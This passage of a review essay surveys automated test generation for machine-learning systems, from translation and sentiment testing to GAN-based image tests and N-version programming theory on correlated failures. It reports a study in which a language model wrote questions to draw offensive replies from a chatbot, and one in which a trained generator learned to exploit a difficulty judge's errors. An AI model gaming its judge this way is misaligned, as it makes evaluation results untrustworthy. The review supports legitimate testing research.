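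Other teams changed the transformation. In *Improving Machine Translation Systems via Isotopic Replacement* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced TransRepair's fixed vectors with a neural language model that measures how similar two words are in a given sentence. Their tool, CAT, detected 129% more translation bugs than TransRepair. In *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance* (2021), Ji, Feng and colleagues inserted optional phrases instead of replacing words. By the time they submitted the paper, Google had fixed 15.4% of the errors they reported, Bing 32.0% and the Chinese service Youdao 14.3%. A fix is decent evidence that the fault was real, because it means someone other than the testers accepted it as one.

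Xie and colleagues kept the sentence pairs that five existing tools produce, including SIT, PatInv and CAT, and changed only the method of comparing translations. Their method matches each fragment of one translation with its counterpart in the other and compares their meanings. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, by 29.9% on average. So in translation testing around 2023, much of the tools' inaccuracy came from how they judged the outputs, which better inputs would not have fixed.

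### Sentiment and fairness

Sentiment tests usually need the changed sentence to keep its original label, but BERT's replacement words can change it. A tester who uses a masked model for such a test must also check that the new word carries the same sentiment, usually with another learned model or an incomplete dictionary. For example, the dictionaries that Gupta and colleagues used did not list "confirmed" and "affirmed" as synonyms.

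This may be why simpler transformations are still used. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, test a pretrained classifier with synonyms, typing errors, changes of word order and negation, none of which needs a language model. Negation also allows a relation in which the answer should change. For example, a classifier that labels "The film is good" as favourable should not give the same label to "The film is not good".

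Fairness tests need particular words rather than likely ones. *BiasFinder* (2021) defines fairness as a metamorphic relation: two sentences that differ only in a demographic detail, such as gender, should receive the same sentiment. Testers had often built such pairs from a few templates with blanks for the demographic words. *BiasFinder* argues for creating templates automatically, to get more varied and complex sentences. Translation can also change with gender. In July 2019, Sun and colleagues found that when Google Translate translated a sentence about "good" research into Chinese, "good" became "very good" if men did the research and "a lot" if women did.

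Using a masked model to choose the demographic word is risky. If its training text mostly paired a job with one sex, the model would rank words for the other sex low, and a short list of its suggestions might omit the words the test needs to compare. It is safer for a person to choose the groups and for the model to vary the rest of the sentence.

When the tested system writes text instead of labelling it, there are no labels to compare. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), testers instead expect the responses to the original and changed prompts to be consistent in sentiment, meaning and regard, which is the attitude a text expresses towards a group. *GenFair* (2025) removed or changed attributes such as sex, race and age in prompts to GPT-4.0 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and checked whether sentiment and tone stayed the same. If a learned classifier scores sentiment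 and tone, its own biases enter the oracle.

### From one word to the whole sentence

BERT can write entire sentences if a program repeatedly masks a position and has the model refill it. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, compared sentences written this way with those from GPT, an early model that writes from left to right. Human raters gave BERT's sentences 2.65 out of 4 for fluency and GPT's 2.80, but GPT's sentences overlapped with one another about four times as much as BERT's did. Testers who have since moved to large language models have faced the same trade-off between fluency and variety.

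*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025) gives the fullest account of the newer approach. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues first interviewed seven translation specialists about how they look for a system's weaknesses. Most entered some text, looked for a small error in the translation, and kept editing the text to make the error worse.

Their method, MT-breaker, automates this loop. It starts from a seed, an English text from WMT, an annual translation contest. The tested system translates the seed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the text and its translation and rewrites the text to be harder to translate. After ten rounds, the program keeps whichever version got the worst translation.

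A model scores each translation against its own source, without seeing a correct translation. This is called quality estimation, and it involves no metamorphic relation. The team averaged the scores of two such models, a prompted Gemini model and MetricX, which was built for the purpose. They tested four translation systems, all from Google, on five languages. They also asked Gemini to write difficult texts from scratch, without seeing any translations, and kept the hardest of every ten.

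| Source of the test texts | Quality by Gemini | Quality by MetricX | Naturalness | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing WMT texts | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 247 |
| Written from scratch, hardest of ten | 73.9 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, starting from a WMT text | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, no starting text | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 148 |

All scores except the topic counts run from 0 to 100, and a lower quality score means a harder test. MT-breaker produced the hardest texts by far when it had no seed, but they were contrived and repetitive. When it started from a seed, it kept the variety of the originals. A pilot's remark about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes", which is natural English but hard to translate.

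Asked to write an exceptionally difficult text from scratch, the model repeatedly produced "It is what it is" and the quick brown fox sentence. Without help, a language model can produce a very narrow range of texts when asked for hard tests. The seeds and the translator's output did much to widen that range.

The two judges disagree about one comparison. The seeded MT-breaker texts are harder than those written from scratch by Gemini's scores, but easier by MetricX's. The human check matters because the generator, both judges and every translator in the table came from Google. Professional annotators scored Gemini 2.5's translations into Czech and German. The seeded texts were still harder by their scores, but considerably less so, with drops of about 7 points in one language and 3 in the other, compared with about 18 and 10 from the automatic judges.

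Professional translators also translated the same texts, and their translations scored about as low as the machine's. This fits a suspicion raised by Zouhar and colleagues. Text on the internet mostly discusses what is hard for human translators, so a language model may imitate it and write tests that are hard for people rather than tests that are especially hard for machines. They also checked whether a model writes easier tests when it is also the translator, and found no discernible bias.

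The need for a reliable judge also limited the edits the generator could make. Some of the specialists had tested translators with ungrammatical sentences, mixed languages, repeated words and broken formatting. The team told the language model to make only grammatical edits, partly because quality-estimation models learn mostly from grammatical text and might misjudge anything else. The tests therefore left out kinds of input that users do type, even if the generator could have written them.

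In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) train the generator instead of only prompting it. When they prompted a small Llama model to make WMT texts harder, the translations were no worse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that stayed grammatical and lowered the estimated quality of the translation. The average score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Human raters scored translations of the originals at 56.5 out of 100 and translations of the rewrites at 41.3, though they also found the rewrites somewhat less natural.

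Training a generator against a judge has risks. One version of the generator learned from Sentinel, a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate without seeing a translation. Its texts became much harder according to Sentinel but slightly easier according to COMET, so it had mostly learned to exploit Sentinel's errors. The version trained on two translators' COMET scores generalised much better, but its output also lost variety as training continued. By step 3,500, the word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in its output. The team used the model from step 2,000, before this loss of variety.

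Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, return to replacing one word at a time, but choose words by how much they should raise Sentinel's difficulty estimate rather than by how well they fit. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Translation quality on a related score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 for texts that a language model wrote on request. In principle, this method can choose words that BERT would never have suggested. However, the search drifts into gibberish on its own, so the final step selects the candidate that is most predictable under another language model, Qwen. This step restores some of the preference for likely wording that limited SIT.

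## The case for training the generator on the tested system's own data

A search for hard-to-translate text can drift into gibberish, and developers learn very little from a translator's failure on gibberish. Images have the same problem. A network trained to read handwritten digits has ten possible answers, so it returns one of them even for a picture of static, for which nobody has defined a right answer.

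A learned system rarely has a written specification. Its training data are the nearest thing to one, and its measured accuracy applies only to inputs like those, so a failure on other kinds of input doesn't contradict anything the developers claimed. If the generator learns from the same data as the tested system, it will mostly produce the kind of input the system is meant to handle. On this view, that overlap makes the tests relevant, even though it also limited DeepRoad's tests.

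### Rejecting improbable tests

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, contrast neural networks with ordinary programs, which usually check their input first and return an error if it makes no sense. A network usually has no such check, and much the same neurons process sensible and senseless inputs. Failures on senseless inputs therefore look like any others, and a developer has to sort through them by hand.

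The proposed remedy, distribution-aware testing, scores each candidate test by how probable it is given the training data. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the tested system. The VAE compresses an image into a short code, then turns that code into a probability distribution over possible images. The software uses this distribution to calculate how probable the original image was. Images score higher the more they resemble the training data.

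To choose a cut-off, the team needed images that were certainly wrong for the task. For a digit reader, they used pictures of clothing and picked the cut-off that best separated clothing from digits, with error rates below 2%.

They then applied the filter to tests from three earlier tools. DeepXplore alters images until several networks classify them differently, DLFuzz makes small changes that push a single network towards an error, and DeepConcolic computes inputs that activate chosen neurons. Across eight networks that read handwritten digits or house numbers, the filter rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic.

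Tests rejected as invalid also made the tools look more thorough. All three tools try to activate as many neurons as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program. In one case, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 69% of a network's neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

The score can also steer the search. DeepXplore repeatedly adjusts an image to increase an objective, and Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to it:

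new objective = old objective + λ × probability under the VAE,

where λ sets how much the score counts. The modified tool produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. It needed 1.7 minutes per valid test instead of 4.7. However, the VAE that guided the search also decided which results were valid, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

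A second filter, built on a generative model called PixelCNN++, gave very different results for some tools. The VAE had rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three digit networks and under 1% for a fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them for all four. "Invalid" here means improbable according to a particular model, not unrecognisable to people. The team also had to choose its datasets carefully, because a VAE trained on the CIFAR10 photographs can rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than it should.

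### Searching among plausible images

A tester can avoid most of the nonsense by searching the VAE's codes instead of the pixels. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, encode a real image, vary its code, and decode each variant into a new image. With E for the encoder and i₀ for the starting image, the search looks for an image i that

minimises |E(i) − E(i₀)|, subject to system(i) ≠ system(i₀).

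The method looks for the smallest change in the code that changes the tested system's answer. Searching over pixels in a similar experiment produced static, while searching over codes produced something like a digit. One result was halfway between a 4 and a 9. Such an image has no clear right answer, so it is better evidence of where the system's boundary between the two digits lies than of whether the system is wrong.

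The search can still reveal a training fault. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up some of the labels for 0 and 1 before training a classifier. As they mixed up more labels, the search could more easily turn one digit into the other, and this effect appeared well before errors rose on the ordinary test set. They acknowledge that the VAE was trained on only a sample of all plausible images, so it may be a poor guide to the rest.

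### Changing one feature of a face

VAE images tend to be blurry, and a search over whole codes changes many features of the image at once. If a face gets new lighting, a new expression and different glasses, the tester can't tell which change caused a failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) addresses both problems with a tool called Detect.

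Detect uses StyleGAN, a kind of GAN that builds an image in layers. Early layers mostly set shape and pose, and later ones set texture and lighting. A list of numbers called a style vector controls each layer, and each number is called a channel. Many channels each control a single visible feature, such as the eyebrows, though the separation is imperfect. The StyleGAN in these experiments has 9,088 channels.

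For a classifier that decides whether a face is wearing glasses, Detect works as follows:

1. Generate a face and record the classifier's logit, its raw score before any conversion to a probability. A positive logit means "glasses".
2. Calculate how sensitive the logit y is to each channel s, using the derivative α = ∂y/∂s. The preferred version averages this over ten slightly altered copies of the style vectors. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the top five in each fine layer.
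3. Change one of these channels at a time by a fixed step ε, in the direction that makes the classifier less confident: s becomes s − ε · sign(α) · sign(y).
4. Keep the changes that reduce confidence by more than 40% of the original logit.
5. Show a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, the face before and after the change, along with a map of the differences. It decides whether the change affected the glasses. A majority vote over several faces settles whether the channel is relevant to the task.
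6. For the relevant channels, search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, and have the vision-language model label the resulting face.

Suppose a classifier gives a face with glasses a logit of 5. Detect's confidence oracle tolerates a drop of up to 40%, which here is 2. Changing one channel reshapes the eyebrows and lowers the logit to 2.5. The classifier still labels the face "glasses", but Detect reports a fault because the classifier's confidence should not have depended on the eyebrows. The oracle amounts to an invariance relation with a tolerance, and a feature that fails it is called spurious.

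Changing another channel alters the glasses themselves. If the classifier then answers "no glasses", it is right if the glasses have disappeared and wrong if they are still visible. This check is the misclassification oracle, and it needs the new label from step 6 because the correct answer may have changed. Chen and colleagues show examples of both outcomes, and of faces on which changing an irrelevant feature was enough to change the classifier's answer.

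The comparison used two classifiers with almost the same accuracy and 88 random starting points. ResNet50 had all its layers adjusted on CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity faces, while SWAG kept its pretrained weights fixed and learned only a new final stage.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes to relevant features | 329 | 55 |
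| Influential changes to irrelevant features | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

About two thirds of the changes that strongly affected SWAG had nothing to do with glasses, compared with about a fifth for ResNet50. These irrelevant changes included face width and lighting for SWAG, and eyebrow height and clothing for ResNet50. The team had chosen SWAG because of its reputation for ignoring irrelevant features. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this difference, which is good evidence that testing within the familiar range can still reveal a lot.

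Detect was also faster than Mimicry, an earlier tool that blends whole StyleGAN images. On the glasses task, Detect took about 1.3 seconds compared with Mimicry's 97, and its images kept much more of the original structure. For car detection, however, Mimicry got closer than a simplified version of Detect to the point where the detector changes its answer.

The evidence that the tests help repair a classifier is weaker. Retraining ResNet50's final layer on a mixture of real and generated faces raised its accuracy on held-out generated faces from 93.5% to 100%. But those faces came from the same generator, StyleGAN, and accuracy on real faces stayed at 99.7%, so the gain may not extend beyond StyleGAN's images. The vision-language model is another weak point because its output determines which changes count as faults. The team compared several such models' answers with those of 69 people and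 chose a model that agreed well with them.

The most developed tool of this kind, by Chen and colleagues, relies partly on outside data, although they describe its generator as trained on the tested system's distribution. They took StyleGANs already trained on large collections of faces, dogs or cars, then trained them further on a few thousand images from each task. They did this because, they say, a generator trained from scratch on the tested system's dataset usually learns a narrower range of features.

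### Using one model's weaknesses to find another's

A second argument for sharing data is that models trained on similar examples often develop similar weaknesses, so inputs that fool one will often fool the other. This helps a tester who lacks the resources to search for such inputs on the tested system directly, or who wants to reuse tests made for an earlier model.

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, measured how far tests carry over in this way. They trained five designs of image classifier on the same small photographs and five language models on the same film reviews, with ten copies of each design. They generated tests for every model and grouped the failures into types. Then they calculated what share of the fault types exposed by a model's own tests would also turn up with another model's tests:

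share recovered = (fault types found by both sets of tests) / (fault types found by the model's own tests).

Models with related designs tended to recover more of each other's fault types. Examples include the image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, and the language models BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. For the film reviews, the more closely two models' output probabilities agreed, the more fault types they tended to share. The typical rank correlation was between 0.45 and 0.63, where 1 means identical ordering.

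For images the pattern was less reliable. When the tests were slightly altered photographs, one measure of similarity, based on the networks' internal activity, correlated with transfer at 0.43 to 0.55 for four designs but at −0.22 for the fifth. With GAN-made images, the correlations were positive but mostly weaker. Tambon and colleagues conclude that no single measure works everywhere, so a tester has to check which one predicts transfer in each case. Their results support the general idea that similar models share weaknesses. But because they compared tested systems with one another, not with a generator, they don't show that a generator should share the tested system's data.

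The extreme case is to use the same model as both the generator and the basis of the tested system. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, to write half a million questions for a chatbot built on Gopher. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in all, drew offensive replies. The classifier that identified those replies was a smaller version of Gopher with extra training on labelled conversations, so the generator, the chatbot and the classifier all came from the same family of models.

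This shows that a model can expose a large number of its own failures. It doesn't show that the shared origin helped, or how many failures the questions and the judge missed. Perez and colleagues warn that, because of biases in the training data, the generator favours some topics and groups of people, and the judge can overlook harmful replies. They recommend generating very large numbers of questions and prompting the generator for neglected subjects.

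Rewarding the generator for success narrowed its questions further. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but most of the questions targeted the same weakness. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

### Rare inputs that really occur

The main objection to distribution-aware testing is that the filter can fail to distinguish nonsense from rare real events, because both are improbable given the training data. As Dola and colleagues themselves explain, a low score means that the tested system had few training examples near that input. One would also expect the system to fail on such inputs, so a filter that removes them may discard some of the most useful tests.

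The case depends largely on which distribution the tests should follow. Speth, Jasper and colleagues want tests to lie within the distribution of real-world data (*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*). This is sensible, but a training set is only a sample of that data. A filter trained on it may reject a picture of something rare but real, such as an overturned lorry, even if the picture comes from another source.

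Settings that improve image quality can further narrow the range of generated images. Detect uses truncation, which pulls StyleGAN's codes towards the average image, by 30% of the way for faces and 50% for cars. This makes the pictures cleaner, but unusual faces and cars become less likely.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues proposed using a separate detector, much like the guard in DeepRoad, to reject unfamiliar inputs before they reached the network. Testers would then check the network on familiar inputs and the detector on a much wider range. This makes sense for software that can safely refuse an input. It suits a car less well, because someone still has to drive when rain makes the inputs unfamiliar. The detector also needs test inputs, and a generator confined to the training data can't supply all of them.

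Dola, McDaniel and colleagues later responded by looking for rare inputs on purpose. *CIT4DNN* (2024) begins with the fatal crash of a Tesla whose Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both common, but the combination was dangerous.

CIT4DNN searches a VAE's codes for rare combinations of values. Training gives the codes a roughly normal distribution in every dimension, so a code's distance from the centre shows how unusual it is. CIT4DNN divides each dimension into 20 equally probable intervals and chooses codes so that every feasible combination of intervals in any three dimensions appears at least once. To get rare inputs, it accepts only codes whose distance from the centre would occur about once in 10,000 random draws. For handwritten digits, it covered all the rare combinations in 74 seconds, while random sampling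 covered 88% of them after an hour and 1.5 billion attempts.

The team tested pairs of models on five datasets and counted a fault whenever the two disagreed. Dividing the faults by the number of tests gives these rates:

| Dataset | Faults per 100 typical inputs | Faults per 100 rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| Clothing | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| House numbers | 18.6 | 24.6 |
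| Aircraft runways | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Simulated driving | 6.0 | 6.0 |

On four of the five datasets, rare inputs exposed more faults. This supports the objection as much as the reply, because filtering out rare inputs would have removed the tests that exposed the most faults. But some of the increase may be false alarms, since two models can disagree about a malformed digit without either being wrong. Dola and colleagues measured realism only for typical inputs, and they expect codes too far from the typical range to produce images that no longer resemble the training data.

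The argument from shared weaknesses also gives a reason to doubt disagreement as an oracle. Both models in each pair learned from the same data. If that gives them the same weakness, they may make the same mistake and agree, so the test will pass.

The driving result is the most discouraging, because rare cases matter most in driving. The VAE may be the cause. Only 27% of the real driving images had a generated image close to them, compared with 75% for handwritten digits, so the rare driving inputs came from a model that had learned the driving data poorly. Or rarity may have been the wrong target. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation for Testing* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN selects unusual inputs without targeting the tested system's weaknesses, which unusual inputs may not expose.

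CIT4DNN can only recombine features that the VAE has learned. Matthew Dwyer, who worked on both of these studies, has since helped develop *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a tool that draws on outside data. It uses a pretrained diffusion model to change one aspect of a scene, such as the weather or the colour of the vehicle ahead, while keeping whatever the requirement depends on. The team tried it on a network trained to find large rocks in photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. The network missed the rocks when the diffusion model added a dust storm, which never appeared in the dataset.

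## The case that generator and tested system must fail independently

A generator trained only on the Mars rover photographs could hardly have added a dust storm, so the network's weakness would probably have stayed hidden. Engineers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of the same program.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed.

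Some engineers also wanted to use the technique for testing. To avoid working out the right answers by hand, they would run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept any answer on which both agreed. CIT4DNN uses the same oracle when it counts a fault only where two networks disagree. Both methods depend on the two systems rarely making the same mistake.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

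Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why even isolated teams should be expected to make the same mistakes. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might take on a job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on it. Now pick two programmers at random. The chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs that users supply gives

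P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E means the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. (E[θ])² is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. A variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, even if their programmers copied nothing from each other. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

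They illustrate the effect with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The gap is small because the chance of tails differs little between the conditions. Reliable programs fail on only a few inputs, so variation in difficulty between inputs matters much more. In one hypothetical population, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a majority vote that fails on fewer than one in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. With the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, seventeen are needed.

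### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile at whatever had caused them. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, including those from intermediate steps.

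The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

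Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 inputs with shared failures.

The shared faults seem to have come from the subject matter rather than from the specification or one university's teaching. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities.

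Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and the agents' programs also failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

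*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that majority votes among three of the 27 programs from the 1986 experiment were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs, although some trios did worse than some individual programs. The 1986 result is therefore not a good reason to avoid using multiple versions, though people often cite it as one. A check can still catch many failures when it shares some weaknesses with the system it tests. For example, test inputs written by Gopher drew thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model.

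### Methods that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to work differently, say with different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

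P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

That is only a possibility, and in their 2001 review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming it in a real project. They did find that if two methods are equally reliable, one program from each makes a better pair than two from the same method, even when the covariance is positive. But adding a very different method may do more harm than good if it is also much less reliable.

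Tests can also differ in which faults they are likely to miss. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program. Here, a fault's difficulty is the chance that a given method misses it. The data came from an experiment in which students checked two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven of the students read the code and 36 ran tests.

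One planted fault was missed by only 15% of the readers but 94% of the testers. Across that program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%. If those misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. The estimate is lower, at 17.9%, because the two methods tended to struggle with different faults. In the other program, the estimate is 19.9%, slightly above the 19.4% expected under independence. These figures are calculated from the separate miss rates, not observed from pairs at work, and sixteen faults are very few. Still, they show negative covariance in one program and slightly positive covariance in the other, with the same people using the same two methods.

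### Two test suites with the same average

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, a security researcher, brings this mathematics to generative models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers pipelines in which one family of models writes software, guards it and tests it, and asks how often a flaw gets past all of them. The algebra works equally well for a learned system and the tests meant to expose its failures. Let b(x) be the chance that the tested system fails on input x, and t(x) the chance that the tests miss that failure. If nothing but x itself links the two, then

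rate of undetected failures = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t).

A gap in generating the inputs, validating them or judging the answers raises t(x). If the two models share training data, b(x) may also be high for the same inputs, as with the slang use of "sick".

The average miss rate of a test suite reveals nothing about this overlap. Suppose that 90% of a system's inputs are common and 10% are rare, and that it fails on 2% of the common ones and 40% of the rare ones. It therefore fails on 5.8% of inputs overall. Compare an everyday suite, which is good at exposing failures on common inputs, with a rare-case suite, which is good at exposing failures on rare ones:

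| | Common inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures of the tested system | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| Miss rate of the everyday suite | 30% | 90% | 36% |
| Miss rate of the rare-case suite | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| Failures the everyday suite misses | 54 | 360 | 414 |
| Failures the rare-case suite misses | 70 | 36 | 106 |

Both suites have an average miss rate of 36% over all inputs, but the everyday suite misses 71% of the system's failures and the rare-case suite only 18%. An independent suite would miss 36%. The covariance between the suite's miss rate and the system's failure rate is about +0.021 for the everyday suite and −0.010 for the rare-case suite. The ideal is therefore a suite that works best where the system is worst, rather than an independent one.

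The averages are taken over the inputs that the system meets in use. Gibberish that no user will ever type has no weight in the formula, and catching failures on it does not make a test suite more useful. So someone who wants the generator to match the tested system's training data can accept the whole calculation. The disagreement is over whether the training data represent real use well enough. If they do not, distribution-aware testing pushes t(x) towards 1 for rare but real inputs.

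### Estimating the overlap

Ghanem proposes a measure called the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = (rate of undetected failures) / (failure rate × miss rate on independently planted faults).

If we divide the top and bottom of the ratio by the failure rate, it becomes the share of the system's own failures that the tests miss, divided by the share of planted faults that they miss. A value of 1 indicates independence. If the value is above 1, the tests are worse at catching this system's failures than at catching faults in general, and if it is below 1, they are better. The ratio is about 2.0 for the everyday suite and about 0.5 for the rare-case suite.

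Planted faults are necessary because the system's own failures can't show how good the tests are in general. Ghanem's instructions are mainly about software, but for a classifier the procedure might go like this:

1. Collect a sample of inputs from real use and have people label them. This gives the failure rate and shows which kinds of input cause the failures.
2. Run the generated tests, and record how many of those failures belong to a kind that the tests also exposed. The rest are undetected.
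3. Plant faults without looking at where the system fails. One way is to wrap the classifier in a small program that returns a wrong answer for chosen kinds of input.
4. Run the same tests on the altered system and record the share of planted faults that they miss.

Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each class of fault, with confidence intervals, and measuring it again whenever either model changes. The ratio is specific to a pair of models, so the same generator's failures might be nearly independent of one tested system's failures and strongly correlated with another's.

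The ratio depends heavily on where the faults are planted. The values 2.0 and 0.5 assume that planted faults follow the mix of real inputs, with 10% on rare ones. If half of them fell on rare inputs, the everyday suite would miss 60% of the planted faults and its ratio would drop to 1.2, although it would be just as poor at finding the system's real failures. Step 1 also takes a lot of work. Testers turned to metamorphic relations to avoid labelling new inputs by hand, but here they would have to label enough of them to find failures that their own tests had missed.

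A ratio of 1 also does not mean that the tests are good. A suite that misses 80% of failures on every kind of input is perfectly independent of the tested system, yet it misses more failures than the everyday suite. The same trade-off arises with program versions, and it matters when the independent generator is an older or weaker model.

### What the two models can share

Ghanem's central hypothesis in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is that models with a common origin fail together across building, defending and testing. The paper reports no experiments. It lists what such models may share, including training data, the base model and the training procedure, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

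Shared training data is the most intuitive source of shared failures and one of the hardest to isolate. Ghanem cites a comparison of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models from several companies. The models made broadly the same coding errors. Overlapping training data could explain this, but so could Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some tasks are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson's students had no common training set, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. To show that shared data is the cause, an experiment would have to vary the data while holding the difficulty of the inputs fixed.

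There is more direct evidence that models with a common base model or a similar design tend to share faults. The related models that Tambon and colleagues compared tended to share more fault types. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, found that image classifiers with different architectures varied more in their answers and in the parts of a picture they relied on. Both studies compared systems that do the same job. A generator does a different job from the system it tests, so the overlap between a classifier and an image generator might be larger or smaller.

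The claim that a shared training procedure causes shared failures rests mostly on argument. Ghanem suggests that models with the same safety training and evaluations pick up the same habits, and cites evidence that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. This bias in scoring may or may not lead a judge to miss failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Across 38 models, those that produced their outputs in similar ways tended to get the same questions wrong, even after allowing for how capable they were. But this similarity was inferred from the outputs alone, so the results don't show whether the data, the base model or the training procedure caused it.

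Ghanem's list omits labels, which belong on it for a learned system. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that a coding agent that misreads a specification may write a program and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. When a system learns from examples, labels take the place of the specification. If annotators had marked "That concert was sick" as a complaint, a classifier and a judge trained on their labels would both call it negative, and the test would pass. This is an inference from the software case, not a measured effect. The error would also be easy to overlook, because it would not count as a failure if the same annotators labelled the sample in step 1 above.

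Ghanem prefers ordinary programs and mathematical proofs as oracles wherever they exist, because they don't depend on what a model learned. Similarly, when Baresi and colleagues let a driving model steer a simulated car, a collision counted as a failure regardless of how any network interpreted the scene. But these checks make only the judging independent. The diffusion model still determined what the scenery looked like, so the simulator couldn't reveal crashes that would happen only in scenery the model didn't generate.

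People can also provide independence, but not automatically. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt the model's assumptions, and recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the verdict. A tester who checks only the violations a tool has flagged faces a similar problem, because the tool's output determines what the tester looks at.

### Where the three cases part

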